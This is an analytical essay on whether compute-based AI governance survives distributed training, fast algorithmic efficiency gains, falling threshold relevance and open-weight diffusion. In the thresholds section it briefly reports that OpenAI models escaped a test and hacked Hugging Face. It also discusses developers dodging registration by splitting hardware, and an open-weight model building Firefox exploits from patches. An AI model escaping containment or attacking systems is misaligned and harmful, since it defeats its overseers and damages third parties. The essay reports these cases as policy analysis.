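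Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, made the opposing case in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, saying that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could compare records to catch customers who split their orders to stay under reporting thresholds. Even a divided run would need data centres too large to keep secret, with conspicuous fibre-optic cables between them.

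The claim that new cables would reveal distributed training has held up worst. It is true of Epoch AI's 23 sites, which exchange gradients at every step, but Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run needed no new cables. If the method works at frontier scale, regulators will no longer be able to detect such training by looking for new cables. The argument from ownership has held up better, because DiLoCo reduces communication between chips but not the number of chips needed. It still assumes that frontier training will keep needing more computing than all but a few companies can gather. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication than pretraining, which could make distributed training more attractive.

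In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan say they think some policy tools will stay effective and others will weaken. They argue that export controls will stay useful because having many good chips remains an advantage however a developer arranges them, and because big companies can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make. Policymakers might even make the controls more precise by paying more attention to chips' memory and the connections inside each server, since distributed training still depends on both.

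They expect decentralised training to make runs harder to notice and stop. Structuring becomes easier, and cloud providers don't share information or monitor workloads well enough to catch it. A fully decentralised network would have nobody in charge whom a government could order to shut it down. They also see benefits, such as less concentrated power and the chance to train on private data that its owners would never give to an AI company.

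No such network existed when they wrote in 2025, and Covenant-72B was only partly one. Its contributors exchanged updates through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use. Decoupled DiLoCo uses a central synchroniser. A government that wanted to stop either kind of run would know whom to contact. Projects that depend on strangers also have to advertise for them, which makes secrecy difficult. A single organisation that trains across its own sites does not need to advertise, so it is the harder case for a regulator. The rules that count linked data centres together are aimed at this case.

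Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, evaluates how feasibly developers could escape registration and monitoring by scattering their hardware, and argues that regulators must write rules that can detect and prevent this. The paper's countermeasures include whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. A memory threshold would be especially suited to detecting DiLoCo training, because each site has to hold the whole model, however rarely the sites communicate.

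## How fast does the computing needed for a given capability fall?

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a training run needs, while spreading the run over many sites does not. Algorithmic progress has probably cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three to six each year, though the plausible range is much wider. Hardware improves more slowly, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of matching an existing model by a factor of roughly four to eight each year.

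Better hardware makes a run cheaper and reduces the number of chips it needs. It does not reduce the number of operations, as better algorithms do, so it cannot bring the run below a threshold counted in operations.

### Cheaper and faster chips

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, grows 37% a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites similar figures from 2023, with price-performance doubling every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general.

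Individual chips have sped up faster than that, but they have also become more expensive. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its successor, the H100, is 3.2 times as fast. The number of chips in a cluster can therefore fall faster than the cluster's price.

Some of the extra speed comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed of an H100 and multiplies the speed of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips by 4.4, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on backslashN's post. This saves a developer time and money but doesn't help it stay under a limit on total operations.

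Slow memory leaves chips idle while they wait for data, and a memory shortage makes servers more expensive without making them faster. The 2026 shortage may therefore have slowed the improvement in price-performance, but the figures Heim and Koessler cite are too old to show it. Even if price-performance stopped improving entirely, that would matter much less than progress in algorithms.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

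Algorithmic efficiency is how few operations it takes to reach a given capability. Researchers improve it with better model designs, data and training settings. It is hard to measure because developers adopted new methods and built bigger clusters at the same time, so a better model could be due to either.

The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year.

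Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer models and got a figure of about sixfold. They first had to deal with the fact that benchmarks wear out: once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test cannot tell them apart. So they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, by fitting this equation to 1,324 scores:

- score = σ(α × (C − D))

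Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

A second equation relates capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

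- C = k × log F + b

The value of k shows how much capability a developer gains by using more computing, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues then estimated progress in three steps:

1. They found k by comparing models that share a training recipe but used different amounts of computing. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
2. Keeping k fixed, they worked out b for models that were at the frontier when they came out. It rose by 0.297 a year.
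3. They converted this into operations. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 5.9, the operations needed for the same capability fall almost sixfold each year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Using the first Llama family gives a fivefold fall per year, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall per year. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they found a ninefold fall.

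As a rough check, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the same scale. Better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half, with no extra computing. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of AI progress at perhaps 60% or 80%, and Kaplan wrote that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities.

### Why one estimate is as high as 60

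The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures their capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computing. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year on an average that gives more weight to the more reliable lines.

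This method measures the computing needed to catch up with an existing capability. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can copy its methods or train on its model's answers, so they may reach the same capability with far less computing than the first developer could have. The analysis also includes gains from training after pretraining, which the 2024 paper largely left out.

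A few wasteful models don't explain much of the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of computing for what they could do, so later models could easily beat them, but leaving out both lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and barely moves the median. It is more worrying that the rate varies from twofold a year at one level of capability to about 30,000-fold at another, and that some of the lines connect only two or three models. Newer models may also be better prepared for the particular benchmarks. Many of them also do more computing before answering, which reduces the computing needed in training but increases the computing needed for each answer.

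| Estimate | Data | What it measures | Yearly fall in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining needed for a given performance | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Training needed for a given capability | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | The same | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |
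| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025 | Least training yet used to match a given score | 16- to 60-fold |

All of these figures assume a single rate of efficiency improvement for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues warn that computing needs might instead fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but they did not have enough data to check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this. In 2017 and 2018 developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, so it helped developers with big clusters much more than those with small ones. If many improvements are like this, the rate measured at the frontier overstates how quickly training becomes possible on modest hardware.

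Progress in algorithms may also depend on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this by treating investment in computing as a source of better algorithms. They measure capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and conclude that growth in capability must be proportional to growth in computing. If they are right, a limit on chips would eventually slow progress in algorithms too.

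But progress may have sped up since these researchers collected their data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. Bigger training runs could explain some of the fall in loss, so it is too early to raise the efficiency estimates by the same amount.

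### How quickly a cluster shrinks

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

- N = C / (s × u × t)

In this formula C is the number of operations the run needs, s is the rated speed of one chip, u is utilisation (the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice) and t is the length of the run in seconds. For 10^26 operations on H100s over 90 days at 40% utilisation:

- N = 10^26 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

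Two years later, a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the operations if efficiency improves threefold a year, or a 36th if it improves sixfold. The costs below are based on a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which Heim and Koessler use but call rather optimistic.

| | At the start | After two years at 3-fold | After two years at 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
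| H100s for 90 days | 32,500 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Power, without cooling | 41 MW | 4.6 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Cost if price-performance grows 1.37-fold a year | $126 million | $7.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Cost if price-performance stalls | $126 million | $14 million | $3.5 million |

Heim and Koessler give a lower cost for a 10^26 run, $70 million, which implies that each chip does almost twice as much useful work. Using their figure would not change the proportions.

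The last two rows show how small the effect of the memory shortage could be. If the shortage stopped price-performance from improving for two years, the cost would be just under twice what it would otherwise have been, and the number of chips would not change.

In the sixfold case, a run that at first needed a site satellites can pick out would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. It would still be slightly above the limit of about 760 H100s in the November 2026 export rule, but would fall below it about a month later. In the threefold case, falling below the limit would take almost three and a half years from the start.

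Applied over the same two years, MIRI's figures give results that are hard to believe. If the computing needed fell 16-fold a year, the developer would need 127 H100s, and if it fell 60-fold a year, it would need nine. A follower can copy a leader's methods only once, and improvements that depend on scale would help less as the training run shrank. So catch-up rates are probably reasonable for the first year after a new capability appears but unreliable after that.

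### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Anthropic provided direct evidence of how little computing a leading model can need. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, and wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Many of the models used far less than 10^26, according to posts by Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, described in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret. McCandlish admitted that publishing them would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

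Nesov's estimates give an idea of how far off outsiders were. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, for the first version of its Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate to 25,000 H100s and cut the assumed model size by almost a third.

According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan also predicted that even a developer that did not limit the speed of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. This matters more for regulators than the figures for 2026 because, if he is right, frontier training would never again need more than about 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

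Even a small training run may come from a large company. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The quarter's spending would pay for about 80 training runs of 10^26 operations at $126 million each. Some of the money goes to answering customers' questions, running experiments and generating training data. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A regulator might well miss the run that produced a particular Claude model, even though Anthropic itself would be hard to overlook.

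### Are the strongest models below the threshold too?

backslashN took the disclosure as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One proposal, called Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, a secret project could use the published methods on chips that nobody is watching. Another commenter drew the conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A's designers assumed, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long as they hoped.

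Nesov read the same statement more cautiously. "Most" of the models released in 2026 could mean the various Opus 4 models and their smaller relatives. The statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Prices offer some support, though it is weak because they also reflect demand and profit margins. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Training a model five times as large on the same amount of text takes five times as many operations, so Mythos would have passed 10^26 if the earlier models used more than 2 × 10^25.

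The cautious reading is probably right about Anthropic's very largest models, but it does little to support the threshold. Nesov supposes, as an example, that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations to train Fable 5, released in June 2026, and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 in December would then take only about 10^26 operations, which is right at the threshold. However much computing Mythos and Fable used, Anthropic has said that some of its models below the threshold advanced the frontier when they came out.

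The disclosure covers only one company. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but has no access to their data. OpenAI and Google may still be using well over 10^26 operations for their best models.

### Do fixed thresholds still make sense?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that governments should not write fixed numbers of operations into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her reason is that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The causes include better algorithms, modifications that typically take less than 1% of the computing used in pretraining, and computing used after training has finished.

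The last of these has become more important as models have learned to reason at length. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with less computing than the threshold might perform as well as one above it if the user lets it work longer on each problem. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. But the threshold cannot simply include the computing used to run a model, because the total would depend on what each user does with it.

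Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They agree that computing is a very crude measure of risk. More computing tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of those links is exact. They argue that a threshold should therefore only pick out models for a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine which safety measures its developer must take. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

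Computing suits that role because a developer can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. It is also hard to manipulate, because with any given set of methods, using less computing produces a less capable model. A developer could more easily make a model do badly on a benchmark on purpose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives ease of use as the main reason laws rely on training compute, despite its flaws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that thresholds based on computing or cost may be the only workable option until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. If developers only have to register their models, a badly chosen threshold will at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

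That last argument works for a threshold that is too low. If a threshold is too high, models that never reach it never get the closer look. On Anthropic's figures, 10^26 now misses models that any regulator would want to examine. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it.

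So Hooker was right about the number, and sooner than the defenders of thresholds expected. Heim and Koessler had thought that the link between computing and risk would weaken slowly. They said that regulators should update thresholds and that better algorithms are a reason to lower them, but they also gave reasons to raise them, such as the growing number of small developers that could afford a large run. Many people then saw this growth as the bigger problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26, enough to strain the agencies overseeing them. If other companies become as efficient as Anthropic, fewer models will be above the threshold, and they will not necessarily be the most capable ones.

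Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining is also out of date. They gave it because later training usually took about 1% as much computing as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning now makes a large difference to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. SB 53 avoids this particular mistake by counting later training as well.

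A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter if it is set lower. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, the number the EU uses. McCandlish expects it to bring more Claude models under regulation, so at least some of them must have used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But the lower threshold would not work for long. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in about 15 months if it improves sixfold. California took more than 15 months to go from passing SB 1047 to having SB 53 in force.

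## Do efficiency gains spread the frontier or only what trails it?

Better algorithms and cheaper chips mostly spread capabilities that the leading developers had some time ago, because the same improvements also help the leaders advance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to reach each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year, which also helps the developers with the biggest budgets.

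Under the performance effect, new capabilities should keep appearing first in the largest clusters, which cluster reporting covers well. But the access effect eventually brings any given capability within reach of clusters too small to report, so the rule misses later uses of it there.

### A leader and two followers

In Pilz and colleagues' model, a developer's performance p depends on its investment i:

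- p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h is hardware price-performance, which turns dollars into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. As both improve over time, a given performance p requires less investment (the access effect), and a given investment i yields higher performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

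Suppose a capability X costs $200 million to train today and the cost falls fourfold a year, the low end of the combined estimates for algorithms and hardware. Three developers each keep the budget for their largest run constant. The table shows each budget divided by the cost of X at the time, so a developer can train X once its figure reaches 1.

| Year | Cost of X | $100 million budget | $5 million budget | $100,000 budget |
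|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | $50 million | 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 3 | $3.1 million | 32 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 6 | $49,000 | 2,048 | 102 | 2 |

By year 6 even the smallest developer can train X, but the largest can afford a run 2,048 times the size X requires. The $5 million company has a twentieth of the leader's budget throughout, which keeps it about 2.2 years behind (log 20 divided by log 4).

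Real leaders increase their budgets. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, has grown about fourfold a year. If the leader in the example did the same while the others kept their budgets constant, its advantage over the $5 million company would grow from 20-fold to 1,280-fold in three years.

Pilz and colleagues also describe how followers can catch up. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so extra computing barely improves the leader's results. A leader can also publish its model's parameters, or lose them to thieves, and then others don't need to train their own model. Secrecy makes catching up harder. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

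### Few developers at the front

Only a few companies can now afford the largest sites. A gigawatt-scale AI site costs about $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's comparison with Bitcoin mining. Stargate's Abilene site needs nearly 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, so it probably cost around $35 billion, and Colossus 2 is even larger.

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026, with Google close behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, compared with 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer.

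Some leaders have their own chips as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in Google's TPU chips in a single quarter. Pilz and colleagues expected custom hardware to widen the gap, because a company's own researchers probably get it earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

It is less clear that the leaders still need this computing for bigger training runs. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that computing power tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than people expected. But Vladimir Nesov guesses in a comment on backslashN's post that the large model Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the usual threshold. If that is right, the largest models will still need clusters too big to overlook, even if many very good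 models don't.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the easiest trailing models to measure, because anyone can download and test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

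The lag keeps growing until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. Raschka's older examples show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate, recorded in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

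The measured lag depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Public questions can leak into training data, or developers can tune their models to them, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

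*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts China's GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates a shorter lag of 4 to 7 months for the earlier GLM-5.2 and for DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model on cyber. By that assessment cyber was one of its stronger areas, so it isn't safe to assume that dangerous skills lag behind general ones.

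A lag of a few months does not mean that small developers can train these models. If the operations needed to train a model of given ability fall three- to sixfold a year, a developer matching a four-month-old model still needs 55% to 70% of the operations used to train the original. A developer with much less than that must have better methods or learn from the leader's model, for instance by training on its answers. So the developers of the best open-weight models probably either invest heavily themselves or learn effectively from the leaders' models.

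But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Followers in the numerical example needed years to afford the training, while downloaders only have to wait for someone else to do it. Because they don't need a training cluster, a reporting rule based on such clusters doesn't cover them.

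### How many models will pass the thresholds?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each compute threshold. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and that developers would keep dividing that training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of that training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

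| Operations | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

These are median forecasts of the cumulative total, with 90% ranges in brackets.

The forecast for 10^25 implied 23 models by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. The count reached 30 in April 2025, after six releases in two months. Had that pace continued, there would have been about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its range.

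The higher thresholds look less certain. Two models were above 10^26 operations in April 2025, so matching the median would have required five more by December. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 figures used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so those figures included no models above 10^27 halfway through the year, compared with a full-year median of two.

All these counts also depend on outside estimates, which were typically too high for Anthropic, so some Claude models may have been in the 10^26 row by mistake. Because the forecast concerns how much computing developers will use, a newcomer that matches last year's frontier with a tenth of the operations adds nothing to the count, even though this kind of spread worries regulators.

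Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. It covers a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that many models, but a moving threshold stops covering a capability once the frontier has moved far enough past it, even if the capability is still dangerous.

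### Being ahead, or reaching a fixed level

Some dangers depend on who has the best model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software security, where a defender with the strongest model might find and fix a flaw before an attacker with a weaker one can use it. Trading and lawsuits also reward whoever is slightly better than an opponent. If the main worry is one company or government gaining a decisive advantage of this sort, watching the few largest clusters remains sensible, even if many people can train last year's model.

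A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is about as dangerous three years later, even if much better models exist by then. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. A model that its developer can't control also stays dangerous. Leading companies might recognise the problem and refuse to deploy such a model, but the number of others able to build one would keep growing.

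Nesov similarly says that how bad Anthropic's disclosure is for monitoring agreements depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Some biological tools may require very little. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took 10^20 operations. One H100 could do that in about three days, so no cluster rule would have caught it. The case for cluster reporting rests on dangers that first appear in large general-purpose models.

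### How long visibility lasts

For a danger of that kind, the time between the frontier reaching it and regulators losing sight of it is:

- T = log(C / V) / log(g)

Here C is the number of operations used to train the first model with the dangerous capability, V is the number in the largest training run that can go unnoticed, and g is the factor by which the operations needed for that capability fall each year. The table uses the threefold and sixfold rates from the previous section.

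| Largest run that escapes notice (V) | C = 10^26, 3-fold | C = 10^26, 6-fold | C = 5 × 10^26, 3-fold | C = 5 × 10^26, 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^24 | 41 months | 25 months | 59 months | 36 months |
| 10^25 | 25 months | 15 months | 43 months | 26 months |
| 10^26 | None | None | 18 months | 11 months |

The first row shows what a data centre just under the limit in the November 2026 export rule could do in 90 days. The second row corresponds to the EU's threshold and the third to California's.

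The 2023 order's threshold for reporting clusters would have done worse than any of these. A cluster just below it could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so from the start, cluster reporting would have missed a dangerous model that took 10^26 operations to train.

The table is optimistic in assuming that every cluster or run above the limit gets reported and that the owner won't train for longer than 90 days. Followers may also catch up faster than algorithms improve in general. At 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's two estimates, the 15 months in the second row would become 10. McCandlish also expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. That would raise g and shorten every entry.

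Open weights could shorten the interval much further. If a large developer matches the dangerous model in three to seven months and publishes its own weights, everyone has the capability well before most of them could have trained it unseen. Reporting still has some use, because a government that knows who is training such a model can ask about the release in advance. The US government could do that with Amazon, but it has no comparable power over the developer of Kimi.

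### Is that enough time to adapt?

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period", and argue that society should use it to prepare. Large developers would test for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. Governments could then commission defences, restrict laboratory equipment, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. On this view, cluster reporting succeeds if it gives enough warning, even if the capability still spreads.

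The warning can come earlier than the published lags imply. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. If a developer tells the government when it first sees the capability, the government has more time to prepare.

Pilz and colleagues warn, however, that during a long pause at the frontier the access effect would let more and more developers build the dangerous model, and that preventing this could require global coordination and strict oversight of computing. The leaders would also lose some of the advantage that makes their models useful for defence.

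The objection is that a few months are no longer enough. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox versions, at about $1,000 each.

No one can enforce safeguards on a model that people run themselves. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's findings were slightly more positive. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but was potentially harder to hijack than other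 Chinese models.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is less gloomy about the wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". More people and money have gone into repairing software, and Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. Lambert also expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

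Lambert's optimism is reasonable for software, where a company can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days, but not for measures that need new rules. The Commerce Department's cloud proposal was still unfinished almost 15 months after the 2023 order that called for it. That is at least twice as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cybersecurity. If a government waits until a frontier model can help with a biological weapon before it starts writing rules on DNA orders, an open-weight model will probably be able to help before the rules take effect.

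## What can training reports miss when capability comes from other work?

Reporting rules work best for a model that gets its capability from one long pretraining run on tightly linked chips. Developers now gain a lot of capability in other ways, most of which leave fewer traces. They can do much of their reinforcement learning on loosely connected chips, where it looks like ordinary use of a model. They can let a finished model work longer on each problem, which involves no further training. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers may need only a few chips for less than an hour.

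### How much pretraining leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored higher still. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A regulator who knew only the pretraining loss would have judged the three models about equally capable.

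The shift is also visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, since developers were also building bigger clusters.

### Reinforcement learning over the internet

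A model's attempts at its tasks during reinforcement learning are called rollouts. Generating them is inference, and it usually takes most of the compute. The chips that generate them don't have to exchange gradients with each other.

Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, took advantage of this to train a model with 32 billion parameters on chips contributed from around the world. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the cycle:

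1. A central group of trusted machines sends the current model to relay servers.
2. Contributors download the model and generate answers to maths and programming problems. A formula assigns the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones.
3. Software checks the maths and runs tests on the code.
4. Validators confirm that each contributor used the right model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and producing the necessary evidence slows contributors by only about 1%.
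5. The central machines update the model, while contributors keep working with a slightly older version.

At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 64 GB. Downloading it at 500 megabits per second, the top speed for Covenant-72B's contributors, would take about 17 minutes. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so contributors upload very little. In decentralised pretraining, by contrast, each contributor has to send back changes to the whole model.

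Contributors also need less memory, because they don't store the optimiser's data. Prime Intellect's contributors could use consumer-grade graphics cards, although a 64 GB model needs at least three 24 GB cards. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, would need about 50 H100s per rollout site, compared with about 280 per site for basic DiLoCo. Fifty H100s are a fifteenth of the limit in the November 2026 export rule.

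INTELLECT-2's quality is less clear. Jaghouar and colleagues report that it improved on QwQ-32B, the reasoning model they started from. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They couldn't say whether the cause was decentralisation or a more general problem with this kind of training.

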